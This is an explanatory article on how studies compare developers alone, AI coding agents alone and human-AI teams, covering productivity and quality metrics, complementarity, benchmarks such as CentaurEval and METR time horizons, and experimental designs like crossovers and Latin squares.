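# Human-in-the-loop and fully automated AI coding: how studies measure productivity, code quality and maintenance cost

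## The three ways of writing software and the terms used to compare them

Software development is the work of writing, correcting and extending the instructions that computers run. For most of its history, people did this work by hand, with tools that completed names or flagged errors. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text and code, can now write working programs from a description in plain English. A developer can use one as an assistant or give it the whole job. Employers and researchers want to know which arrangement is faster, which produces better code, and which produces software that costs less to maintain. Their studies compare up to three conditions, meaning the alternatives being tested.

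In the human-only condition, developers do the task without generative AI, which produces new text or code. In the model-only condition, an AI system turns the written instructions into final code with no human help. In the collaborative condition, often called human-in-the-loop coding, a developer does the task, may use AI, and decides what to submit.

### One bug report, handled three ways

Suppose a customer of a small online shop complains that the shop takes her discount off twice when she reloads the checkout page, and someone on the support desk files a bug report.

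A developer working alone reads the report and reloads the page on a test copy until the fault appears. She searches the codebase, the full set of the shop's source files, and finds that every page load subtracts the discount from a running total. She rewrites the calculation so that it starts over each time and adds an automated test that reloads the page twice and compares the prices. She then opens a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase submitted for review before anyone merges it into the shared version. A colleague reads it and asks whether gift cards have the same fault. They do, so the developer fixes that too, and the colleague merges the change.

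A coding agent can take the same report as its instructions. An agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges the task done. Here it searches the code, edits the calculation, runs the tests, revises the edit based on any error messages, and then delivers a finished change. Nobody answers questions along the way, so if the report omits the gift cards, the agent can learn about them only from the code.

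A developer can use AI in many ways when fixing a bug. She might write the fix herself and have the AI write the test. Or she might give an agent the whole bug report, reject its first attempt because it fixes the website but not the phone app, point it to the calculation that both use, and submit its second attempt under her own name.

People can take part at four steps, and the conditions differ in who is there at each.

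| Step | Developer alone | Agent alone | Developer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying: stating what is wrong and what counts as fixed | A person writes the report; the developer asks about gaps | A person writes the report and adds nothing later | The developer expands the report for the AI |
| Steering: changing course during the work | The developer decides every step | Nobody | The developer redirects the AI or takes over |
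| Reviewing: checking the change | The developer, then a colleague | Nobody, until the final code exists | The developer, then a colleague |
| Merging: accepting the change into the codebase | A person | A person or an automatic rule, after the task has ended | A person |

Work still counts as fully automated if a researcher only grades the agent's finished change, but it is collaborative if a reviewer's comments go back to the agent for another attempt. The collaborative condition also includes developers who are allowed to use AI but don't, so an experiment that defines the condition this way measures the effect of access to the tool, which can be much smaller than the effect of heavy use.

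Even "without generative AI" is hard to enforce, because a human-only developer who looks up an error message may get AI help without asking for it. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) had this problem while collecting studies for *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, their review of research on AI coding assistants, because Google generates an AI summary with most searches. One of those summaries supplied a candidate paper.

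### Autocomplete, chat and agents

The AI tools in the collaborative condition have become more capable and have also changed in kind. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three generations. Autocomplete tools, such as the early GitHub Copilot, suggest the next few words or lines based on nearby code. Chat tools answer requests in ordinary language and can write whole functions. Agents take a high-level task and repeatedly plan, execute, check and revise. The paper's experiment ran in late 2024, before agents were common, so its results describe developers using autocomplete and chat.

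How closely people review the output varies just as much. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for giving in to the tool and forgetting that the code exists. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's rule that a developer who has reviewed, tested and understood every line is not vibe coding, even if the model wrote all of it. *Coding With AI* (2025) places vibe coding at the end of a spectrum where people intervene least. *Vibe Coding* also describes a programmer, Peter Steinberger, who ran about a hundred agents at once on one codebase without reading what they wrote. Because he still chose the tasks, his work arguably counts as collaborative, as does that of someone who checks every line. A study that reports only that developers worked "with AI" therefore leaves out how closely they reviewed the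 code.

The model-only condition has changed the most. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long the people took, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In METR's original plot, the time horizon of the strongest models doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the measurement in November with tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer.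 The discount bug, an afternoon's work, is a task of this kind because it has a clear test for success.

According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, a task that calls for judgement, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's agents also had uneven results inside the company, completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model.

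In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that the task length implied by benchmark scores, at 80% reliability, is 33 times what OpenAI records in its own work. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. His explanation seems right, though incomplete, and it affects any comparison of the three conditions because a task suite made only of machine-checkable problems will overstate how well an agent works alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes human-in-the-loop work, in which researchers run agents all day, often several at once, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

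### What "better" could mean

Productivity is output for a given input, but software has no agreed unit of output. Lines of code were an early candidate. By that measure, a fix for the discount bug that deletes ten lines has negative output, even if it is the best fix.

Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, a 2021 article that many later studies borrow from, argue that no single metric can do the job. They propose five dimensions, whose initials spell the name:

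- Satisfaction and well-being: how fulfilled developers feel, and how healthy and happy they are. Surveys usually supply this.
- Performance: the outcome of the work, such as whether the code reliably does what it should.
- Activity: counts of things done, such as pull requests, code reviews or commits (saved sets of changes).
- Communication and collaboration: how people share information and fit their work together, for instance the quality of reviews.
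- Efficiency and flow: progress with few interruptions and delays.

Forsgren and colleagues recommend measuring at least three of the five dimensions and including at least one measure of people's own perceptions. A team that counts both commits and pull requests has still measured only one dimension, activity. They give the example of the pandemic, when some measures of output rose after developers moved to working from home, while surveys and interviews showed people struggling, some of them close to burnout. Improving one dimension can also worsen another, as when a developer who shuts out interruptions fixes her own bug sooner but keeps a colleague waiting for a review.

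The framework's five dimensions do not include trust. An early version, under the working name FACTS, did include it, according to *Five years later*, a look back with the framework's creators in the newsletter of DX, a company that measures developer productivity. The omission is awkward for AI tools because how much a developer trusts the output affects how much of it she checks.

Code quality is about the code itself, regardless of who wrote it or how long it took. It covers whether the code works, how often it fails, whether it resists attack and how easily a person can read it. Wittig and colleagues counted 29 different measures of quality in the research they reviewed, including test coverage (how much of the code the automated tests run), bug counts and developers' opinions of readability. These measures can disagree, since readable code can still calculate the wrong price.

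Maintainability is the part of quality that shows up later. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it in standard 25010, whose 2023 edition is reprinted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024): the "capability of a product to be modified by the intended maintainers", effectively and efficiently. ISO divides it into five parts:

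- modularity: a change to one component does not disturb the others;
- reusability: other systems can use the same pieces;
- analysability: a maintainer can trace a fault and foresee what a change will affect;
- modifiability: a change does not bring in new defects;
- testability: someone can design and run a test that settles whether the software meets a requirement.

ISO's definition of maintainability refers to "intended maintainers", a phrase that matters more now that AI agents may also maintain code. ISO's note to the definition mentions support specialists, business staff and end users, but not AI systems. Code that a person finds tangled may be easy for an agent to change, or the reverse, so a claim that AI-written code is maintainable should specify who will maintain it. ISO also lets maintainability mean either a property of the product or the experience of the people who change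 it, so a researcher can inspect the code or time someone making the next change.

Technical debt means shortcuts in code that save effort now but make later changes take more work. In the shop, a developer in a hurry could write a line that adds the second discount back to the price after the page has subtracted it. The customer would pay the right price, but the next person to change the calculation would have to understand both the error and the line that hides it.

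### Kinds of study

If developers who use AI finish sooner than those who don't, the AI may be the reason, or the faster developers may have chosen to use it. Study designs differ mainly in how they account for the second possibility.

A randomised experiment assigns participants to conditions by chance. With enough participants, skill, experience and enthusiasm even out between the groups, so any remaining difference is probably the effect of the condition. In the second phase of their experiment, Borg and colleagues randomly assigned each new participant code that an earlier participant had written with or without AI. The new participants extended this code without using AI.

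In an observational study, researchers compare people without assigning them to groups. Borg and colleagues treat their first phase, the writing of that code, as observational. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter for participants who used an AI assistant, and the estimated speed-up for habitual AI users was 55.9%. The larger figure may reflect practice with the tools, the kind of developer who adopts new tools early, or both, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two.

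Difference-in-differences is a way of getting more out of observational data. It compares the change over time in a group that adopted a tool with the change in a group that did not. Say that developers in the adopting teams merged 20 pull requests a month before the tool arrived and 26 after, while developers in other teams went from 18 to 21 over the same months. The estimated effect is

(26 − 20) − (21 − 18) = 3 pull requests a month.

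The second bracket represents changes that affected both groups, such as a quiet holiday season or a new release schedule. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If the adopting teams were already speeding up, the estimate includes that gain in the tool's effect.

All of these designs yield estimates, which are uncertain because each study includes a limited number of people. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. If a trial finds developers 20% faster with AI, with an interval from 5% slower to 40% faster, the data are consistent with both a large benefit and a small slowdown. Researchers call a result statistically significant when the interval excludes zero or the result passes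 an equivalent test. Google's trial with 96 of its developers, which Borg and colleagues summarise, found an average speed-up of 21%, but this was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for proficiency and familiarity with the task.

### Why studies of "productivity" disagree

Michels and colleagues compare two well-known results. Field experiments in companies found that developers with AI completed 26% more tasks a week. A randomised trial by METR, with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, found that they took 19% longer per task with AI. Both results can be true, because a developer who starts an agent on the discount bug and turns to something else may wait longer for that fix and still complete more tasks that week. Michels and colleagues also conjecture that gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature codebases, but they note that none of the studies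 they reviewed was designed to test this.

Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 papers, 27 that set out to measure productivity and 18 others that reported outcomes along SPACE's dimensions. They recorded every "marker", their term for anything a study uses to represent productivity or something close to it, and found 187 different ones. The median paper in each group used five, so two studies can both report findings about productivity without having any measure in common.

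Even studies that use the same measure can be hard to compare. Some timed tasks directly and reported seconds, hours or percentage changes, while others asked developers how much time they thought they had saved. Wittig and colleagues concluded that such results can usually be compared only by direction (faster or slower), not by size. Related markers can also give opposite results. One study found that pull requests took longer to merge but that more of them merged on time.

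The method of measuring shifts the answer as well. Of the results that rested on developers' perceptions, 71% favoured AI, against 55% of those that rested on objective measures. Part of the gap may lie in the questionnaires. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean that nothing changed or that she got slower, and the answer sheet cannot tell the two apart. The percentages count results without regard to their size, and some papers contributed several, so Wittig and colleagues call their statistical tests exploratory. I would still expect the direction of the gap to hold up, because

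 Michels and colleagues list the same divergence between self-report and independent measurement among the patterns in their own review.

Studies also differ in which confounders they consider. A confounder is a factor that influences the outcome and could be mistaken for the effect of the AI. Wittig and colleagues found 44 of them in the 27 productivity papers, but the median paper discussed one, and 21 of the 44 came from a single paper, METR's trial. The most frequent was developer experience. Junior developers seem to gain more from AI, while for senior developers some studies found smaller gains, some found none and one found a decline. Two trials with different mixes of junior and senior staff could therefore disagree even if they measured the same thing.

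Wittig and colleagues excluded fully automated evaluations, in which a model works through a benchmark without a developer. The 45 papers in their review therefore compare developers with and without AI, while the evidence on agents working alone comes from a separate literature that uses different tasks and scoring. The reviewed papers can show augmentation, the amount by which a developer with AI outperforms the developer alone, but not complementarity, the amount by which the pair outperforms the better of the two working alone, because nobody gave the same tasks to the AI by itself.

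## Comparing developers alone, models alone and the two together

Augmentation and complementarity are both differences between average scores. Write E[human] for the average score of developers who do a set of tasks alone, E[model] for the average score of an AI system that does the same tasks alone, and E[team] for the average score of developers who may use that system. The E stands for "expected value", the average over many repetitions. Then

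augmentation = E[team] − E[human]

complementarity = E[team] − max(E[human], E[model])

where max picks the larger of the two numbers in its brackets.

Suppose a company tests all three conditions on the same set of a hundred bug reports like the one about the shop's discount. Developers alone fix 60, an agent alone fixes 70, and developers with the agent fix 75. Augmentation is 15 bugs and complementarity is 5. If the agent alone had fixed 80, augmentation would still be 15, because it only compares developers with and without the agent, but complementarity would be −5. The developers would then have made the result worse than the agent's alone, perhaps by rejecting correct fixes.

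Researchers who skip the model-only condition would record only the 60 for developers alone and the 75 for developers with the AI, which are the same in both cases. They could report that the AI helps the developers, but not that the developers help the AI, because they would get the same two numbers if the developers simply passed on the AI's output.

The answer can also depend on the measure. A team that fixes 75 bugs when the agent alone fixes 70 shows complementarity in correctness, but the company may prefer the agent if the five extra fixes took two hundred hours of developers' time. So researchers need to calculate both quantities separately for correctness, time, money and whatever else they care about.

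The max in the formula is a lenient baseline, because a company could beat both averages without any collaboration if it knew whether to send each bug to a developer or to the agent. If developers fix 60 bugs and the agent fixes 70, and 50 of those are the same bugs, then perfect sorting would fix 80. A team that fixes 75 beats both averages but falls short of perfect sorting. In small studies, though, the max is too strict. When developers and the agent are about equally good, chance determines which of them scores higher, and the higher measured score tends to overstate the true one, which makes complementarity look smaller than it is.

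*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Few of the experiments had people create anything, and all of them predate agents that run their own tests, so the pooled figure is of little use for judging software development today. Combinations also tended to gain where people alone were better than the AI, and to lose where the AI was better. That pattern is still relevant because models have since overtaken people on many tasks.

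### Running the model-only condition fairly

A model-only score that is too low exaggerates how much people help, and one that is too high makes them seem to get in the way. Researchers should therefore give the agent the same starting files, written instructions, tools and time limit as the developers, and grade its work with the same hidden tests, which are automated checks that neither the developers nor the agent can see.

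*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) takes models through the steps a human participant would take, using an extension built for the code editor the participants used. The extension opens the project, gives the model the task description, feeds back the results of the visible tests, and submits the work when those tests pass or time runs out. However, participants received freshly generated versions of each task, while the models worked through a fixed set of 450. Two experts checked that the versions were equally hard, but giving everyone the same ones would have made the comparison cleaner.

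The internet counts as a tool, so if an agent may search the web, the developers may too. In a public project, either might find the published fix. The model may also have seen that fix in training, which no rule during the experiment can undo, so new or private tasks are safer.

Repeated runs matter because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In its time-horizon work, METR (2026) has each model try each task about eight times and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. If an agent's true pass rate on a task is p, the typical error of a rate measured from n runs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a task the agent solves half the time, the error is 50 percentage points with one run and 18 with eight.

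When a model attempts each task ten times, its average pass rate across single attempts is the fair comparison with a developer who submits once. Counting a task as solved if any of the ten attempts passed would require someone to identify the passing attempt without seeing the hidden tests.

Agents sometimes get stuck for mundane reasons, such as a frozen session, and a researcher who clicks "continue" arguably hasn't helped with the task. Luo and colleagues therefore ran the model-only condition twice. In the strict version, nobody intervened. In the other, a researcher stepped in only for procedural failures that the team had defined beforehand, and gave no hints about the logic or meaning of the task. Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate more than quadrupled but stayed very low, rising from 0.67% to 2.89%. A rule like theirs would allow a researcher to restart a crashed program, but not to suggest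 that the agent consider gift cards. The rule has to be written before the first run, because afterwards researchers could too easily classify any intervention as procedural.

Finally, researchers record cost, usually in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for. Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day on coding agents. Token counts also help make comparisons fair. If a developer and an agent together use four times as many tokens as the agent alone, some of their lead may come from the extra attempts those tokens allowed. A researcher who has the counts can rerun the agent alone with the same token budget.

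### CentaurEval: all three conditions on the same kind of task

Few coding studies include all three conditions, and CentaurEval is the most direct example. Luo and colleagues wrote 45 Python task templates for software engineers, machine-learning engineers and data scientists, at three levels of difficulty. Each template is built around a fairly basic algorithm. To make the task hard for a model, the templates add vague requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code and business rules. They also include repetitive set-up work and unfamiliar libraries, which are meant to slow down a person.

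Forty-five participants each did four tasks, two alone and two with GitHub Copilot, which gave 90 attempts in each condition. The order was counterbalanced so that practice and fatigue would not favour either condition. The sessions were a day apart, and each task had a one-hour limit. The main comparison for the model-only conditions used Claude Sonnet 4 on the 450 fixed tasks.

| Condition | Tasks passed | 95% confidence interval | Average share of tests passed | Tokens per task |
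|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% | 33.53% | none |
| Model alone | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% | 19.23% | 0.50 million |
| Model alone, procedural help only | 2.89% | 1.70–4.88% | 30.13% | 0.52 million |
| Developer with AI | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% | 50.27% | 2.20 million |

Developers alone solved 17 of their 90 tasks, and developers with AI solved 28 of theirs. Developers alone outperformed the AI alone, so augmentation and complementarity are both 12.22 percentage points. The gain is statistically significant on a paired test (p = 0.007) and came mostly from medium and hard tasks. With AI, the number solved rose from 11 to 13 out of 30 on easy tasks, from 4 to 8 on medium ones and from 2 to 7 on hard ones. Average time, counting each failure as a full hour, was about 53 minutes alone and 47 with AI.

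The team used more than four times as many tokens as the model alone, but extra attempts probably don't explain the team's lead. Luo and colleagues report that the model reached only 3.11% over ten attempts, or 4.22% with procedural help.

The model alone scored near zero because Luo and colleagues chose tasks that models fail. Before the study, they had a widely used baseline model try 20 versions of each task template and dropped the template if the model passed more than one. They then had several leading models try ten versions each and dropped the template if any of those models passed more than one. The 0.67% therefore gives almost no indication of how often an agent can do ordinary programming work, and the headline contrast between 0.67% and 31.11% mostly reflects how the tasks were chosen.

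If the filter requires E[model] to be close to zero, the human score will always be the larger solo score, so complementarity will always equal augmentation. The templates also lower the human-only score, because they include tedious work that is hard to finish by hand in an hour.

Luo and colleagues did not determine the team's score in advance, though, so their finding about teams is real: people working with a model more often solve some programming tasks that the model alone nearly always fails and that most people alone cannot solve within an hour. The benchmark does not measure how common such tasks are in real software work.

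Developers alone and the model alone were closer on the average share of tests passed than on the pass rate, which gives no credit for partly correct solutions. The model with procedural help averaged 30.13%, against 33.53% for the developers, and on medium tasks it was slightly ahead, at 29.2% against 27.5%. The two definitions therefore give different gains on medium tasks, where the team's 50.8% was 23.3 points above the developers and 21.6 above the model.

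Participants' accounts suggest that the AI's ideas about strategy contributed to the gain. Eighty percent said they had used it to brainstorm strategy as well as to write code, and 51%, including 12 of the 15 best performers, said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that it proposed. These are self-reports, but experts who read the logs found the same pattern.

The result may also not hold for other developers or newer models. The participants were all East Asian students or recent graduates, recruited through personal contacts and university forums, and all of them regularly used coding agents. Professional developers might score higher alone, and people who are used to an agent may be worse than average without one. The models were the ones Copilot offered in its agent mode on 26 July 2025, which makes them old for this field. Luo and colleagues say that whether a task needs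 a human depends on the model. If a current model passed 25% of these tasks alone and the other scores stayed the same, augmentation would still be 12.22 points but complementarity would fall to about 6. The team's score would probably rise as well, but finding out by how much would require running the study again.

### When the model is better than the person

CentaurEval cannot show what happens when the AI is the stronger partner, because its filter excludes that case. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) covers it, though not for coding. The study analysed the answers of 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People first answered alone, then in conversation with one of two language models. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%.

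After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o added 24 percentage points to a person's score and working with Llama added 16. These figures measure augmentation, the gain over the person working alone, while complementarity is the gain over whichever of the two does better alone. For Llama the two measures are equal, because the person outperformed the model. GPT-4o alone scored 71%, and adding 24 points to the average solo score puts the team at roughly 80%, so complementarity is only 8 or 9 points. Most of the 24-point gain is the gap between the average person and GPT-4o.

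The rest could be a real joint effect, or people could just be choosing the right answer from the two on offer. Riedl and Weidmann looked at questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone. On these, teams beat a rule of always following the more accurate partner by 4.6 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.9 to 8.1. A stricter benchmark counts a team as right whenever either partner would have been. People with above-average skill at working with the AI beat that benchmark too, by 7.0 points, but the uncertainty range of 0.2 to 13.5 barely excludes zero.

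That skill was partly separate from being good at the questions. The correlation between the two was 0.34, so the best person working alone was likely, but far from certain, to be the best with AI. People whose messages showed that they were thinking about what the model knew and didn't know did better with it, but no better without it. Researchers who balance the groups in a coding trial on programming ability alone may therefore still end up with more people who work well with AI in one group than the other.

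Riedl and Weidmann also ran their analysis on older data, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice with an explanation but could not reply to it. On average, these human-AI teams also beat both people alone and AI alone, but on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without AI. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, the teams' advantage over the better partner held for judging the sentiment of texts but disappeared for logical reasoning. A developer who can only accept or reject an agent's finished pull request is much like these advice-takers, while one who steers the agent during the work is closer to the people in the conversations. That parallel is a guess, because a developer fixing a bug doesn't choose from a list that includes the one right answer, as someone answering a multiple-choice question does.

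### Who should give the instructions

*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 experiments, with 737 people, on how to divide the work between a person and a model. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in SVG, a language that describes images as code. In every round, an instructor compared the target with the current attempt and wrote a request in plain language, GPT-5 turned the request into code, and a selector kept either the new version or the old one. Each chain of attempts ran for 15 rounds, and separate human raters judged how closely the pictures matched.

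When people were instructor and selector, the pictures improved over the rounds. When GPT-5 worked alone in both roles, they got worse. The scores started level, but by the last round the human-led pictures scored about 2.7 and GPT-5's about 1.7. People wrote about 18 words at a time and said what to change, while GPT-5 wrote about 755 and described the animal in detail. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help, so length was not the problem.

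Mixed arrangements scored between people alone and models alone. In the closing rounds, chains in which people took three-quarters of the turns averaged 2.23, against 2.02 when they took half and 1.85 when they took a quarter. Dividing the work by role did much better when people wrote the instructions and GPT-5 chose between versions. That arrangement averaged 2.88, statistically no different from people doing both, while the reverse averaged 2.27. If this holds for other software, developers' time is better spent describing what should change than choosing between versions.

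There are a few reasons to doubt that this result holds more generally. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that drawing a giraffe is very different from fixing a checkout page, and the model had no automated tests to detect its mistakes. The human raters also see pictures much as the human instructors do, which may have favored the human-led work. GPT-5's ratings showed no overall difference between the human-led and AI-led pictures. GPT-5 also had to continue for 15 rounds, whereas an agent that could stop when it judged the task done might have submitted one of its better early attempts. The gap was about half as large when Claude Opus 4.5 was the instructor and selector.

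The study compares the team with the model alone, which most coding studies don't do, so it can show that people added something to GPT-5. Because nobody in it wrote SVG code without AI, it cannot measure augmentation or complementarity as defined above. Amateurs would presumably have scored low without AI, so this gap may not matter much for the conclusion.

### One kind of team against another

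Some studies compare two ways of working with AI, without testing developers or models alone. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students work with GitHub Copilot, as a chat and autocomplete assistant, and with OpenHands, a coding agent. Every participant used both tools for 40 minutes each, in random order, in April and May 2025. They got 25% of tasks right with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Correct solutions took 25.1 minutes of the participant's time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. Including the agent's own working time, the total with the agent was 27.9 minutes, so tasks were not finished sooner.

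With 20 people and one task per tool, 25% and 60% would be 5 and 12 people. The comparison of minutes therefore seems to rest on about five Copilot users, who solved different tasks from the agent users, since participants solved some tasks only with the agent. The result is not implausible, but the study is small. Three of its four authors also have a stake in the product, because they work at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

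Chen and colleagues had no human-only or model-only condition. They chose tasks that existing agents had failed, but those failures don't establish a model-only score of zero, so the students can't be credited with the whole 60%. An agent that solves a task one time in three will usually fail it, so choosing tasks by recorded failures will pick up many like that, and the agent would solve some of them if it tried again without help. To show what the students contributed, the study needed fresh model-only runs with the same version of OpenHands and the same 40 minutes.

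Using software to play the human is a cheaper way to study collaboration. In *REALCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 101 command-line tasks in two modes. In the autonomous mode, the agent received the full instructions at the start and worked alone. In the interactive mode, a scripted user released the same requirements gradually, changed some of them, and occasionally tested the agent, for example by asking it to bundle sensitive files. Each configuration ran three times, with a limit of six hours in the autonomous mode and ten in the interactive mode.

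Across 11 models running in Claude Code, the average pass rate was 47.4% alone and 46.8% with the scripted user. Between the two conditions, 17.9% of runs went from failure to success and 18.5% went from success to failure. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that interaction helps in some cases and hurts in others. They may be right, but chance alone would produce a lot of switching. If an agent had a 50% chance of passing each task, 25% of its runs would switch in each direction even under identical conditions. Comparing two sets of autonomous runs would show how much of the switching is due to chance.

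The findings about where the agents fail are more useful. They handled 98.8% of the situations in which a user changed requirements step by step, 54.4% of those in which they had to keep to earlier constraints, and 29.3% of those in which instructions conflicted across turns. Of the interactive runs that passed the task, 91.0% still failed at least one check on how the agent had worked with the user. Real developers might catch some of these failures, which a script can't. So the 46.8% measures how well agents handle requirements that arrive in pieces, and is not an estimate of E[team].

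### What models can do alone in late 2026

Because complementarity depends on E[model], a change in what agents can do alone changes the answer even if people stay the same. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of that. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon comes from a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that the researchers fit for each agent to relate its chance of success to the time a human expert needs for the task. In its simplest form the curve is

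P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, an agent with a horizon of eight hours has an 80% chance on tasks of two hours. The horizon refers to human time throughout, so it doesn't tell anyone how long the agent itself takes.

Long tasks have been the weak point of these comparisons. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of those would take a person eight hours or more. Some of the human times are estimates because nobody did the task. On the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November, public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks,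 the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. Their weak spots in work that calls for judgement included designing evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that they also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

CentaurEval tested models from early in that rise. On the kind of tasks METR can check automatically, the model alone now often does better than the developer alone, so the relevant cases in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review are those where the AI outperformed the human.

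Results from inside companies are lower. Agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On METR's curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon should do far better on tasks that short. Naam's point about automatically graded benchmarks probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI's figure is also biased, because its staff choose which tasks to give agents. They may mostly choose tasks they expect agents to complete, and if they assign harder ones as their trust grows, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement.

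METR's comparison of humans and models does not include the two working together. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026), also from METR, pilots a way to track how the score of a human and model working together changes as models improve. All participants had the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active time. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because this ratio compares two human-model teams on a single task, it does not on its own show how much of the improvement the newer model would have achieved without a human.

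## Assigning tasks and developers to conditions

METR's pilot gave everyone AI and randomized only which model they got. To measure the effect of using AI at all, researchers need to have some work done without it, and they should choose that work at random. They can randomize by task, developer or team.

### What the coin decides

Suppose the shop with the discount bug employs 16 developers, and each of them will fix 15 bugs during a study.

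If a coin flip decides for each bug whether the developer may use AI, everyone works in both conditions. A slow developer is slow in both, so differences in skill mostly cancel, and the comparison is about as precise as 240 bugs allow. But work on one bug can affect the next. If an agent explains the checkout code to a developer on Monday, that also helps her fix Tuesday's checkout bug without AI. Part of the AI's benefit then counts in favour of the human-only condition.

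Flipping the coin for each developer stops that leak, because each person works the same way throughout. The price is precision. With eight developers on each side, chance can easily put most of the fast ones together, and extra bugs from the same people do little to correct for that. Statisticians estimate the loss with

effective number of tasks = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of tasks, m is the number per developer and ρ (rho) measures how alike two tasks by the same developer are, from 0 (no more alike than tasks by different people) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2 in the shop, the 240 bugs carry about as much information as 240 / 3.8, or 63, independent ones.

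Colleagues also affect each other's results. Developers with AI may open more pull requests, which colleagues without AI then have to review. The reviewers fall behind on their own bugs, which widens the gap between the two groups in a way that would disappear if everybody had AI. Randomizing by team keeps most of these effects within one condition, but it loses the most precision. If the 16 developers form four teams and ρ is 0.1 within a team, the 240 bugs provide about as much information as 35 independent ones. Two teams per condition are also too few to balance out differences such as one team maintaining the worst code, so the design only makes sense for companies with dozens of teams.

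### A crossover with two groups and two tasks

When researchers set the tasks themselves, a crossover design gives much of the precision of randomly assigning each task to a condition, and it needs very few tasks. Each participant works in more than one condition, in varied order. In the smallest useful version, researchers randomly split the developers into two groups. Both groups fix bug A and then bug B, but they work in the two conditions in opposite orders.

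Say that bug A takes 60 minutes without AI. Bug B is harder and takes 20 minutes more, but everyone is 10 minutes faster in the second session because they know the code by then. AI saves 15 minutes on either bug. The averages come out like this:

| | First session: bug A | Second session: bug B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | without AI, 60 minutes | with AI, 55 minutes |
| Group 2 | with AI, 45 minutes | without AI, 70 minutes |

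Across both groups, the average time is 50 minutes with AI and 65 without, which gives the correct saving of 15 minutes. Taken alone, group 1 seems to save 5 minutes with AI and group 2 seems to save 25. The harder bug and the later session each add the same amount to one AI cell and one no-AI cell, so their effects cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. A difference in skill between the groups also cancels, because if everyone in group 2 were 12 minutes slower, both averages would rise by 6 minutes.

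The effect of learning cancels out only if it is the same in both groups. Suppose group 2 learns more about the code from the AI's explanations and so finishes bug B in 60 minutes instead of 70. The average without AI falls to 60 minutes and the estimated saving to 10. If group 2 instead relied on the AI to read the code and understood less of it, bug B might take 80 minutes, and the estimated saving would rise to 20. In both cases the error is half the difference in carry-over between the groups. A day's break between sessions reduces tiredness, but developers still remember what they learned, so researchers usually take the two bugs from unrelated code.

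A Latin square extends the plan to more conditions. With three of them, each group meets every condition once, and every condition appears once in each session:

| | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | alone | chat assistant | agent |
| Group 2 | chat assistant | agent | alone |
| Group 3 | agent | alone | chat assistant |

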